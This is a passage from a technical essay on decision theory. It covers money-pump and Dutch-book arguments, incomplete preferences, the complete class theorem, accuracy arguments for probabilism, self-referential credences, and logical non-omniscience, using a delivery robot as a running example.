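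The argument relies on a rule of precaution that forbids choosing an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album, so by the rule it would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the agent might take either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost it $2 instead of $1, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1, so it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it already had.

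Thornley answers that an agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Such an agent won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and won't take the album minus $1 after refusing the album. It can refuse all four offers and keep the egg.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the policy rules out B, because B is worse than some option A that the agent turned down, and the agent has to take C, which it likes even less than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. But an agent that looks ahead wouldn't have turned down A if everything that could follow was worse.

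Gustafsson discusses a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. In his view, an agent that reaches the fourth offer can no longer get the album at full value, so its earlier refusal shouldn't affect its choice, and taking the album minus $1 isn't irrational. But this shows only that the agent could break the policy without being irrational. An agent that knows its program contains the policy has nothing to take precautions against. Gustafsson applies the rule of precaution even to agents that are certain how they will choose, but his argument for doing so assumes separability, which Thornley's policy violates.

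Thornley argues against the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in one respect and at least as good in every other. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth had earlier written that an agent could harmlessly refuse to trade between anchovy and mushroom pizza in either direction, but he retracts this in the post.

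Such an agent can miss out on a sure $1. Suppose a coin toss gives it the egg on heads and the album on tails, and it can then swap whichever it has for the other plus $1. If it never trades across a gap, it has an even chance of the egg or the album, when always swapping would give it the same chances plus $1. But the agent may trade across a gap as well as refuse to, so if it plans ahead, it can choose to swap whichever way the coin lands.

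Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion and presents theorems on how agents with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies. The work has a practical motive, because Thornley has proposed using such gaps to design an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. Critics worry about "trammelling", in which an agent's past choices gradually settle the comparisons its preferences leave open, until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. A comment on Petersen's article objects that the proposal makes all of this happen at the start. That might defeat Thornley's design, but it doesn't restore the money-pump argument for complete preferences, because an agent may settle the same comparison differently in different series of choices, and then no single utility function describes everything it does.

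A representation theorem is still possible without completeness. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops the axiom from a standard system and obtains a set of expected-utility functions instead of a single one. Gustafsson's arguments against cycles and for the weaker form of independence also work without completeness, but his arguments for full transitivity, the stronger form of independence and continuity assume it.

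### Demski's generalized Dutch books

Abram Demski has graded the axioms of decision theory in three tiers. The top tier contains axioms, such as transitivity, that an agent can't violate without exposing itself to a loss. The middle tier contains axioms, such as independence and Cox's assumptions, that seem compelling but can be violated without any particular harm. The bottom tier contains axioms, such as continuity and Bolker's impartiality axiom, that we accept only because a proof needs them. Demski has put completeness in the bottom tier at one time and the middle tier at another.

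In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski tries to derive as much as possible from top-tier arguments. In the game, the agent holds a proposition, some money and some contracts that pay out if certain propositions are true. A bookie first makes offers, always letting the agent keep what it has, and then tests propositions. If the agent holds A and the bookie tests B, the agent ends up with either "A and B" or "A and not B", and any contracts that depend on the result pay out.

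Demski defines regret in two ways, depending on whether the agent still holds its original proposition when the tests begin. If it does, it regrets its trades when it would have done at least as well without them, given the same test results. If it has traded for a different proposition, the trade may have changed what is true, so we can't assume that the tests would have gone the same way without it. The agent then has regret only if every result it could have had by keeping its original proposition would have been at least as good as the one it got. A generalized Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that produces regret however the tests turn out and leaves the agent strictly worse off in at least one case.

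To see how this supports Bolker's averaging axiom, suppose the traveller values "I go to Cardiff" at 10, "I go to Bangkok" at 8, and "I go to one or the other" at 12. She starts with Cardiff and pays the bookie 1 to switch to the disjunction. The bookie then tests which city it is. She ends with either 10 − 1 = 9 or 8 − 1 = 7, both worse than the 10 she had. If she instead values the disjunction at 5, she starts with it and pays the bookie 1 to switch to Bangkok. She ends with 7, but would have had 8 or 10 if she had refused.

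Similar arguments establish transitivity and show that the agent's prices for contracts obey the probability axioms. Demski proves that an agent immune to generalized Dutch books has probabilities and utilities that obey Jeffrey's formula. Conversely, if an agent's preferences fit that formula, they can be extended to money and contracts so that the agent is immune. Because the proof doesn't assume continuity, some values may be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. For the person with the candy bars, the second bar could be worth only an infinitesimal fraction of the value of staying alive.

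The algebra of propositions can be finite, which helps an agent with limited memory. But the contracts must now have the richness that Bolker required of the algebra. As we saw, the robot's preferences about when its parcel arrives fit almost any credences, so its credences now come from its answers to hypothetical questions about contracts. Demski proves that every agent with complete and transitive preferences can answer in a way that meets the assumptions about money, but different answers yield different probabilities.

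Demski is uneasy about how many of those assumptions there are, including that the agent values each contract independently of the others. The proof also needs fractional and negative numbers of contracts, and the definition of regret is clumsy. Slightly different choices might have led to a different decision theory. It is also unclear why an agent, or its designer, should care about imaginary trades that don't resemble any situation the agent expects to face.

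Demski also assumes completeness by requiring the agent to choose something from every set of offers. Thornley considers this a bad argument, because an agent with a gap in its preferences can choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. Finally, the pump works only if the agent ignores its earlier choices, but a real agent could notice the pump and stop trading. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that objections of this kind also apply to a newer, synchronic money pump designed to avoid them.

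### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem also connects avoiding waste with maximizing expected utility. Carlsmith explains it with a farmer who values only apples and doesn't know which of two farms is hers. The table adds a third crop, pears, which she can exchange for apples:

| Policy | Apples on a normal farm | Apples on a strange farm |
|---|---|---|
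| Plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a coin between apples and carrots | 5 on average | 2.5 on average |
| Plant pears | 4 | 2 |

A policy is undominated if no other policy does better on one farm and at least as well on the other. By the theorem, if there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero. Pears are dominated, because tossing the coin does better on both farms. Pears also don't maximize expected utility for any probabilities, because they beat apples only if the probability of the normal farm is below 1/4, and they beat carrots only if it is above 3/7.

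The proof is geometric. We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its results on the two farms. Randomizing between two policies gives the points on the line segment between them, so the available policies form a convex region. An undominated policy lies on the edge of this region, and we can draw a straight line through it with every available policy on one side and every improvement on the other. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two farms, which we can rescale into probabilities. In this example, the probabilities are 1/3 for the normal farm and 2/3 for the strange one.

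The theorem takes the utility function as given and values a randomized policy at its average utility. As Thornley points out, it also assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't be used to defend either axiom. It doesn't require the farmer to act on her own credences either. If she is 99% sure that the farm is normal, planting carrots has an expected value of 0.05, compared with 9.9 for apples, but it is still undominated. Carlsmith adds that if the list of possible worlds is long enough, almost any action is best in one of them.

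### When trades change the trader

Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant throughout each pump, but an embedded agent's preferences may change between trades. Suppose the delivery robot prefers the morning shift today, but tonight's update will make it prefer the evening shift, and tomorrow night's update will switch it back. If it pays 1 each day to switch shifts, it loses 1 a day because its preferences are unstable, even though they are transitive every day.

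A robot that can rewrite its program could also make its plans binding. Gustafsson answers that this adds an option to the original problem, and that the exploiter could make the option too expensive to use. He also thinks that an agent with a plan can still depart from it, and he cites what planning feels like. That is weak evidence about a robot whose program already makes it carry out its plans at no extra cost.

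Limited memory need not prevent the robot from having complete preferences. The robot needs only a procedure for comparing any two options when it has to. Gustafsson compares such an agent to a calculator, which can work out any sum without storing them all. But the procedure must finish in time, and the robot must also be able to work through the whole series of offers in advance. If it can't, its losses may be due to limited computing power rather than its preferences.

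### Offers that depend on predictions

The pumps also assume that the exploiter's offers don't depend on predictions of what the agent will choose. A technician who can read the robot's program could reward cyclic preferences with a free charge. Demski's definition of regret compares an agent's outcome only with what it would have had without trading, because otherwise a bookie could reward irrationality and every agent would be open to a Dutch book.

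In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which causal decision theory recommends a purchase that loses money on average, although the agent could decline and lose nothing. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer can take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

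According to evidential decision theory, he should buy nothing. Under causal decision theory, he evaluates each box using his credence that it contains money, before considering his own choice. At least one box must contain money, because the seller can't have predicted that he would take both. His credences for the two boxes therefore sum to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it.

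Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a sure loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, which weakens the reply some causal decision theorists may give, that nobody can predict them well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then loses 1 − 0.45 × 2.10, or about 5 cents, on average, but still values one of the boxes at at least 5 cents more than its price. Tossing a coin would protect him if the seller couldn't predict how it landed, but she could empty both boxes whenever she saw him toss one. A robot with a deterministic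 program has even less protection against a seller who has a copy of the program.

Punishing randomization also undermines the complete class theorem. If the farmer loses her crop whenever she tosses a coin, pears are no longer dominated, even though no probabilities make them the best choice.

Another reply is that predictors can reward irrationality, as Schwarz argues about Newcomb's problem. This reply is less convincing here, because the buyer could have left with what he brought.

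Causal decision theorists can also point out that their theory's advice already changes over time in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends committing to one box before the prediction and taking both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the prediction explains that change, whereas nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday in their example.

Causal decision theory could be modified so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but he would still buy a box if the seller offered only the boxes. Requiring a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the buyer knows he will make it, doesn't help either, because if he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will buy neither, both look worth buying.

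Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more successful change, replacing the buyer's single probability function with several and judging each option by its lowest expected value under any of them. Each box is probably empty under at least one function, so he buys neither, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this rule violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as each of them. Suppose exactly one box is full, and there are two functions. One gives the first box a 25% chance of being full and the second a 75% chance, and the other reverses these chances. Each purchase is then worth −$0.25 under the rule, but a coin toss between them is worth $0.50 because that is its expected value under both functions.

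## Accuracy arguments and beliefs about one's own beliefs

Dutch books and money pumps show, at most, that an agent could lose something it values. They don't explain what is wrong with the beliefs of an agent that never bets or trades. Accuracy arguments try to explain this. They belong to a wider group of arguments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, that apply the methods of decision theory to belief. In an accuracy argument, the agent's options are the credences it could have, and the value of an option is how close those credences are to the truth.

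### Measuring the distance from the truth

Each proposition has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The error of a credence is the square of its distance from this value, and the error of several credences is the sum of their errors. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. If A is true, its error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, the two terms change places and the error is still 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases, so they dominate the first pair, meaning that they are more accurate whether A is true or false.

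De Finetti proved that every incoherent set of credences, meaning one that breaks the probability axioms, is dominated in this way by a coherent one. He treated the error as a penalty the agent would incur. Joyce treated it as a defect in the beliefs themselves and extended the result to other measures of error.

The proof is easiest to see on a graph with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs of credences are the points on the line segment between them. Moving from any point off the segment to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both ends. With more propositions, the graph has more dimensions, but the coherent credences are still exactly the weighted averages of the possible truths, and moving from an incoherent point to the nearest coherent one still brings us closer to every possible truth.

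No coherent set of credences is dominated. If an agent's credence in A is 0.7, it expects a credence of *q* in A to have an error of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². This is lowest when *q* = 0.7, so the agent can't think that some other credence is sure to do better. A measure of error is called strictly proper if an agent with any coherent set of credences expects its own credences to have a lower error than any others.

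The accuracy argument for probabilism depends on how error is measured. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and we measure error by plain distance instead of squared distance. Credences of 1/3 in each suspect's guilt have a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Credences of 0 in all three have a total error of only 1, whoever is guilty, so an incoherent set dominates a coherent one. Requiring a strictly proper measure excludes this case, but someone who doubts probabilism could reasonably ask for a justification of the assumption behind that requirement, which is that an agent with coherent credences should expect them to be more accurate than any others.

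On the other hand, the theorem needs no structural axiom. It holds for any finite list of propositions, even A and not-A alone, so the delivery robot doesn't need coin tosses or an atomless algebra. Limited memory still causes a smaller problem. If the robot stores credences only in tenths, it might give each of the three suspects 0.3. Its squared error is then 0.67 whoever is guilty. Credences of 1/3 would reduce the error to about 0.667 in every case, but the robot can't store them. Credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would be coherent, but their error is 0.74 if the first or second suspect is guilty. No credences in tenths do better than 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 in every case, so the argument gives this robot no reason to change its incoherent credences.

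### When a credence changes the facts

The theorem compares two sets of credences against the same facts, so it is a guide to what an agent should believe only if adopting a credence doesn't change those facts. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, point out that early accuracy arguments assumed it doesn't, just as Savage assumed that acts don't affect which state obtains.

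Let L be the sentence "my credence in L is at most 1/2". L is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is at most 1/2. If the credence is *x* ≤ 1/2, L is true, and a coherent agent, whose credence in not-L is 1 − *x*, has an error of 2(1 − *x*)². This is at least 0.50, and equals 0.50 only when *x* = 1/2. If *x* is above 1/2, L is false and the error is 2*x*², which is more than 0.50. The best coherent credences are therefore 0.5 and 0.5. But a credence of 0.5 in L makes L true, so the agent would do better with a credence of 0 in not-L:

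| Credences in L and not-L | Error if L were true | Error if L were false | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The third pair dominates the second by Joyce's standard, because its error is lower in both middle columns. But an agent that switched to the third pair would make L false and increase its error from 0.25 to 1.125.

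Michael Caie, whose related proposal about unavoidable losses was discussed alongside de Finetti's argument, used cases like this one in 2013 to argue that rational agents should sometimes be incoherent. The argument relies on the idea, which Caie calls tempting in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, that which credences are rational depends on which are epistemically good. If accuracy is what makes credences good, and an agent knows that 0.5 and 0 would be the most accurate pair, it is hard to see why the agent should have any other.

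We can't avoid the problem by banning sentences that refer to themselves. Campbell-Moore argues that a ban would also prevent us from expressing many ordinary claims and situations. The robot's wiring creates nearly the same problem without such a sentence, because the battery lasts only if the robot's credence that the battery will last is below 0.5.

Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard can also require an agent to have different credences in logically equivalent sentences, or even negative credences. For example, "L and L" is true whenever L is, but whether L is true depends only on the agent's credence in L. The most accurate credences are therefore 0.5 in L, which makes L true, and 1 in "L and L". Negative credences can be required when a proposition is true if the agent's credence in it is above −0.1 and at most 1/2, and false otherwise. A credence of −0.1 in this proposition has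 an error of 0.01, while every credence from 0 to 1 has an error of at least 0.25. The results also depend on how we measure error. Campbell-Moore rejects the standard and suggests that an agent should use its current credences to assess possible ones.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a similar challenge in 2013 without using self-reference. In Greaves's example, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with a probability of 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, *x* is 1, and the best she can do is give each of the ten a credence of 0.5, for a total error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead has a credence of 0 that the child is there, all ten will certainly come out. She can be certain of that too, so her total error is 1, all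 of it from being wrong about the child in front of her.

Greaves considers several ways of extending decision theory to beliefs, including causal and evidential ones. According to Konek and Levinstein, she thinks Emily should take this "epistemic bribe" on any plausible theory based on accuracy. We must then either accept that result and give up the idea that rational beliefs follow the evidence, or reject it and find another account of how accuracy makes beliefs rational.

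### Accuracy in worlds where nobody has the credence

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, distinguishes two kinds of rule. A consequentialist rule, such as Caie's, evaluates a set of credences only in the worlds where the agent has them. A nonconsequentialist rule, such as Joyce's dominance rule, evaluates them in every world, including those where the agent has different credences. Carr notes that Briggs's test for Dutch books works in a similar way to Joyce's rule.

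Carr's main example involves a self-fulfilling belief rather than a self-defeating one. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. If your credence is 1, you will succeed, and if it is 0, you will fail, so either way your error on this proposition is 0. If your credence is 0.5, your error is 0.25 whether you succeed or fail. Consequentialist rules therefore forbid every credence except 0 and 1.

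Carr gives three reasons to think that a credence of 0.5 is nevertheless reasonable. You could have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information is also symmetrical between success and failure. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported both complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between. The consequentialist rules also conflict with conditionalization in this case. If your earlier credence in success, conditional on what the teacher says, was 0.5, conditionalization requires a credence of 0.5 now, but the consequentialist rules forbid it.

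If accuracy were measured by distance from the objective chance instead of from the truth, any credence in the handstand would be allowed, since every credence matches the chance it produces. But if your credence would differ from the resulting chance by 0.5 unless it were 0.79, when the chance would also be 0.79, then only 0.79 would match. Carr sees no reason to think that the evidence supports that credence.

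Carr concludes that we should keep the nonconsequentialist rules, which preserve probabilism and conditionalization. But then we can't justify them by saying that belief aims at the truth, which was most of the accuracy argument's appeal. An agent that wants accurate beliefs has no obvious reason to care how accurate a credence would be in a world where it doesn't have that credence. Carr thinks the rules make sense only for credence functions considered as mathematical objects, not as states of mind, and that they need their own justification before they can support probabilism.

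### Belief states and acts of believing

In reply to Caie, Joyce compares the case to a pill that makes people take one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist may advise you to take the pill and still consider it irrational for you to take one box later. Similarly, adopting credences of 0.5 in L and 0 in not-L could be a good act that puts you in an irrational state.

Konek and Levinstein develop this distinction into a theory. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a man around a shop and records what he buys. If the man has butter on his shopping list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Acts are good if they make the world fit our desires, while beliefs are good if they fit the world. Causing the world to fit a belief therefore doesn't make it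 a better belief.

On this view, an agent is epistemically irrational if, given the facts as they now are, it prefers to be in a different belief state, or should prefer this given its evidence. If Emily denies that there is a child in front of her, the ten other children will come out, and she knows that credences of 1 in all eleven would be more accurate than her own. Her belief state is therefore irrational, although adopting it was the best way to reduce her error. Konek and Levinstein add that building the Large Hadron Collider also improves the accuracy of people's beliefs, but nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to build it.

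Their theory differs from Caie's standard in most of the cases:

| Case | Credences with the lowest expected error | Credences that Konek and Levinstein allow |
|---|---|---|
| Emily's credence in the child she sees | 0 | 1 |
| A jump or handstand whose chance equals one's credence | 0 or 1 | Any |
| A promotion whose chance is 1 minus one's credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L and not-L | 0.5 and 0 | None |

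The last row shows the main drawback. An agent that knows its credence in L is 0.5 can work out that L is true and should prefer a credence of 1, but an agent that knows its credence is 1 can work out that L is false and should prefer 0. Konek and Levinstein accept this as a rational dilemma, and compare it to a pair of buttons that detect your preferences and always deposit more money for the one you don't prefer. They think the dilemma comes from how the world is set up, not from a flaw in the theory.

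That answer is reasonable if the theory's purpose is to assess agents, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide which credence the robot should store. The theory also makes conditionalization less binding. Since it allows any credence in the handstand, it doesn't explain what would be wrong with jumping to 1 if your earlier conditional credence was 0.5.

Konek and Levinstein also assume that agents always know their own credences. The dilemma depends on this assumption, because if an agent had a credence of 0.5 in L but didn't know that it did, it would have no reason to prefer another credence.

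### The contradiction in complete self-knowledge

An agent has full introspection if it is certain, and correct, about what each of its credences is. Suppose a coherent agent has full introspection and is certain that L is true exactly when its credence in L is at most 1/2.

1. If its credence in L is at most 1/2, it is certain of this. It is therefore certain that L is true, so its credence in L is 1, which is more than 1/2.
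2. If its credence in L is more than 1/2, it is certain of this. It is therefore certain that L is false, so its credence in L is 0, which is less than 1/2.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist. Caie's incoherent agent avoids the contradiction because it can have credence 1/2 in L and credence 1 in "my credence in L is at most 1/2", although it knows the two are equivalent.

Weaker forms of introspection can also lead to contradictions. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) studies a simple system of probability axioms for a language that can describe the agent's own probabilities, with a rule that anything provable has probability 1. It considers adding only the principle that an agent which is certain of something is certain that it is certain. Let M be the sentence "I am not certain of M". If the agent were certain of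 M, it would be certain that it is certain of M, and therefore certain that M is false. A coherent agent can't be certain of both M and its negation, so it isn't certain of M, and M is true. But this argument proves M within the system, so the rule gives M probability 1, which contradicts the conclusion that the agent isn't certain of M.

This doesn't rule out an agent that happens to satisfy the principle. The contradiction arises when the principle is an axiom, because the agent must then be certain of the principle and everything that follows from it. Cieśliński and colleagues also show that we can't consistently add the principle that if an agent is less than certain of something, it is certain that it is less than certain of it. But we can consistently add the converse of the first principle, that if an agent is certain that it is certain of something, it is certain of it.

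The agent also cannot treat its own credences as an expert opinion. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle, applied to present credences, requires the agent's credence in L to be *r*, given that its credence in L is *r*. But L is certainly true if the agent's credence in L is at most 1/2, and certainly false if it is higher. The agent can therefore satisfy the principle for 0.4, for example, only by assigning zero probability to its credence being 0.4.

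A rational agent may not need to know its own credences. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even gross failures of this knowledge need not expose an agent to a sure loss if it follows a generalized version of the usual principle connecting its beliefs with its beliefs about them. Like Rescorla's reply to Uchii, this removes one practical argument for introspection. Accuracy is another reason for introspection, because an agent that is wrong about its own credence has a false belief it could have avoided.

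Carr's two kinds of rule give different results for beliefs about one's own beliefs. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will have some particular credence in rain tomorrow. Consequentialist rules require you to be certain tomorrow whether you have it, since you would then be right. A nonconsequentialist rule compares possible opinions from today's perspective. Certainty that you have that credence has an expected error of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while a credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The rule therefore ranks being unsure of your own credence above being certain, even though certainty would make you right. Carr finds this result odd, but adds that requiring certainty is also hard to accept, because psychology could give us good evidence that our introspection is unreliable.

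### Indeterminate credences

If a coherent agent knows its own credences, it has no stable single credence in L. It might instead have a set of credences. Campbell-Moore's *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* looks for indeterminate belief states that don't undermine themselves. It adapts an approach to the liar paradox in which sentences like "this sentence is not true" can be indeterminate in truth value.

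For each credence in a set, we work out which credence the evidence would support if the agent had that one. The set is stable if the results make up the same set. For a liar-like sentence such as L, {0, 1} is stable because a credence of 0 would make L true and so support a credence of 1, while a credence of 1 would make L false and so support a credence of 0.

The credences in a stable set need not be 0 and 1. Suppose a basketball player is sure to make a free throw if her credence that she will make it is at most 1/2, but has only a 10% chance if her credence is higher. A credence of 0.1 supports a credence of 1, and a credence of 1 supports a credence of 0.1, so {0.1, 1} is stable. Some cases have several stable states. Suppose you are sure to do a handstand if your credence in success is above 1/2, and sure to fail otherwise. Then there are three stable states: {0}, where you are determinately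 certain of failure; {1}, where you are determinately certain of success; and {0, 1}, where it is indeterminate which of the two you are certain of.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, develops a related treatment in which some sentences have only a range of probabilities. It allows a consistent form of introspection, expressed with a separate truth predicate, but some ordinary laws of probability fail. For example, if L is a liar sentence, "L is true or L is not true" need not have probability 1.

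But an agent might notice which set it has. Suppose the robot stores {0, 1} for "the battery will last". The circuit that starts low-power mode needs a rule for this case. If it requires a single credence below 0.5, the robot stays at full speed and the battery runs flat. The robot can work this out from the circuit diagram and its own memory, so its evidence supports a credence of 0 rather than the set. But if it changes its credence to 0, low-power mode starts and the battery lasts. The set is stable only if it is also indeterminate whether low-power mode starts, which it isn't, because a physical switch is either on or off.

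A related proposal is that the agent should suspend judgement about L. On this view, suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, different from a credence of 1/2, and we should represent it with an imprecise credence. The proposal suits an agent that can't find a credence it can keep. However, if L is true only when the agent has a single credence of at most 1/2, an agent that knows it has suspended judgement can conclude that L is false.

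### Self-knowledge to within any margin

Paul Christiano and his co-authors proposed a different solution in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They keep single credences and all the probability axioms, and weaken introspection slightly. For any sentence φ and any fractions *a* and *b*, they require that

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

Under their weakened reflection principle, if the agent's credence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. If its credence in rain is 0.7, the agent is certain that this credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7.

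The principle implies that the agent's credence in L is exactly 1/2. If the credence were below 1/2, it would lie inside some interval below 1/2, and the agent would be certain that L is true, which is a contradiction. If it were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that L is false, which is also a contradiction. A credence of exactly 1/2 leads to no contradiction, because every interval with 1/2 strictly inside it extends to both sides of 1/2. The agent therefore knows its credence in L to within any positive margin, but not whether it is at most 1/2.

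The agent also has a credence of 1/2 in not-L, the proposition that its credence in L is above 1/2. But it is certain that its credence in L is below 1/2 + 1/10, below 1/2 + 1/100, and so on. Oddly, it must therefore take seriously the possibility that its credence in L exceeds 1/2 by an infinitesimal amount.

To prove that such an agent is possible, Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some operation leaves at least one thing unchanged. A graph for L can show, for each credence *x* that the agent might have in L, the credence it should have if it knew *x*. This is 1 for every *x* up to 1/2 and 0 for every higher *x*. A credence is stable if the two values are equal, which means that the graph meets the diagonal there. This graph never does, because it drops from 1 to 0 at 1/2. Under the weakened principle, an agent with a credence of exactly 1/2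 can't tell which side of the threshold it is on, so it may have any credence in L from 0 to 1. This adds a vertical line to the graph at 1/2, which crosses the diagonal.

The general proof does the same for all sentences at once. For each coherent assignment of probabilities P, consider all the coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "*a* < P(φ) < *b*". We need an assignment that is among its own candidates. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees one under three main conditions:

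- There is always at least one candidate. This holds because the statements are all true of P, so they are consistent with each other.
- Any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. If both are certain of a statement, so is the mixture.
- Limits preserve the relation. If a sequence of assignments approaches P, and a sequence of their candidates approaches Q, then Q is a candidate for P.

The last condition explains why the inequalities are strict. If P(φ) is strictly between *a* and *b*, then any assignment close enough to P also gives φ a probability strictly between *a* and *b*. This would fail with "at most", because a probability of exactly 0.5 is at most 0.5, but probabilities just above it are not, however close they are. Reflective oracles, which model agents reasoning about one another, rely on a similar kind of uncertainty at the threshold.

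An agent of this kind doesn't face Konek and Levinstein's dilemma about L. Its credence in L is 1/2, and since it can't tell that this makes L true, it has no reason to prefer another credence. Caie's pair of credences, 0.5 and 0, would still be more accurate, so the principle makes coherence compatible with near-complete self-knowledge but not with the aim of minimizing error.

The proof gives no method for computing the credences, and the agent it describes is certain of every logical truth. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves a similar result for logical inductors, which are computable procedures that revise their probabilities for logical sentences day by day. A logical inductor is nearly certain, and correctly so, whether its probability for a sentence lies inside a given interval, unless that probability is within a small margin of an endpoint.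 The margin and the remaining doubt both shrink towards zero over time. If each day has its own sentence saying "today's probability for this sentence is below 1/2", the inductor's probabilities for these sentences approach 1/2, because if they stayed away from 1/2, it could work out whether the sentences are true.

The delivery robot has no such margin in its memory, because it stores its credence as a number and can read every digit. But reading and revising take time. If it reads a credence of 0.4, it concludes that the battery will last and raises its credence to 1. When it next reads its memory, it concludes that the battery will run flat and lowers its credence to 0, and the cycle repeats without end. Campbell-Moore studies such sequences in a revision theory of probability, which keeps classical logic and the probability axioms but makes it difficult to identify any one stage as correct.

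One version of that theory uses the proportion of earlier stages at which a sentence was true. The robot could similarly set its credence each morning to the proportion of earlier days on which the battery lasted. If it starts at 0, its credences are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They approach 1/2, and in the long run the battery lasts on half the days. The robot could predict each day correctly by checking whether that morning's credence was below 0.5, but only if it didn't then change the credence.

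## Agents that do not know all the logical consequences of their beliefs

A logically omniscient agent is certain of every logical truth and of every logical consequence of its beliefs. All the derivations so far assume logical omniscience in some form. Suppose the delivery robot has a credence of 0.1 that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. This seems right, because nobody has computed the digit and the robot has no reason to favour any of the ten candidates. But the digits of π follow from the axioms of arithmetic, so "the digit is 7" is true in every possibility or in none, and its probability must be 1 or 0.

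Each derivation rejects the robot's credence in its own way:

- Cox's plausibilities belong to sets of possibilities. "The digit is 7" corresponds either to the same set as "1 + 1 = 2" or to the empty set, so its plausibility must be that of certainty or of impossibility.
- De Finetti's bookie can trade a ticket on the proposition at 0.1. If the digit is 7, he buys the ticket and the robot is sure to lose 0.9. If it isn't, he sells the ticket and the robot is sure to lose 0.1.
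- In Savage's theory, "win a charge if the digit is 7" has the same consequence in every state. It is therefore the same act as winning the charge outright or as winning nothing, and the robot must value it accordingly.
- In Bolker's algebra, the proposition is either the tautology, which has probability 1, or the impossible proposition, which the agent doesn't rank.
- Credences of 0.1 in the proposition and 0.9 in its negation have a squared error of 0.02 if the digit isn't 7 and 1.62 if it is. Only one of these cases is possible, and in that case credences of 0 and 1, the right way round, have no error at all.

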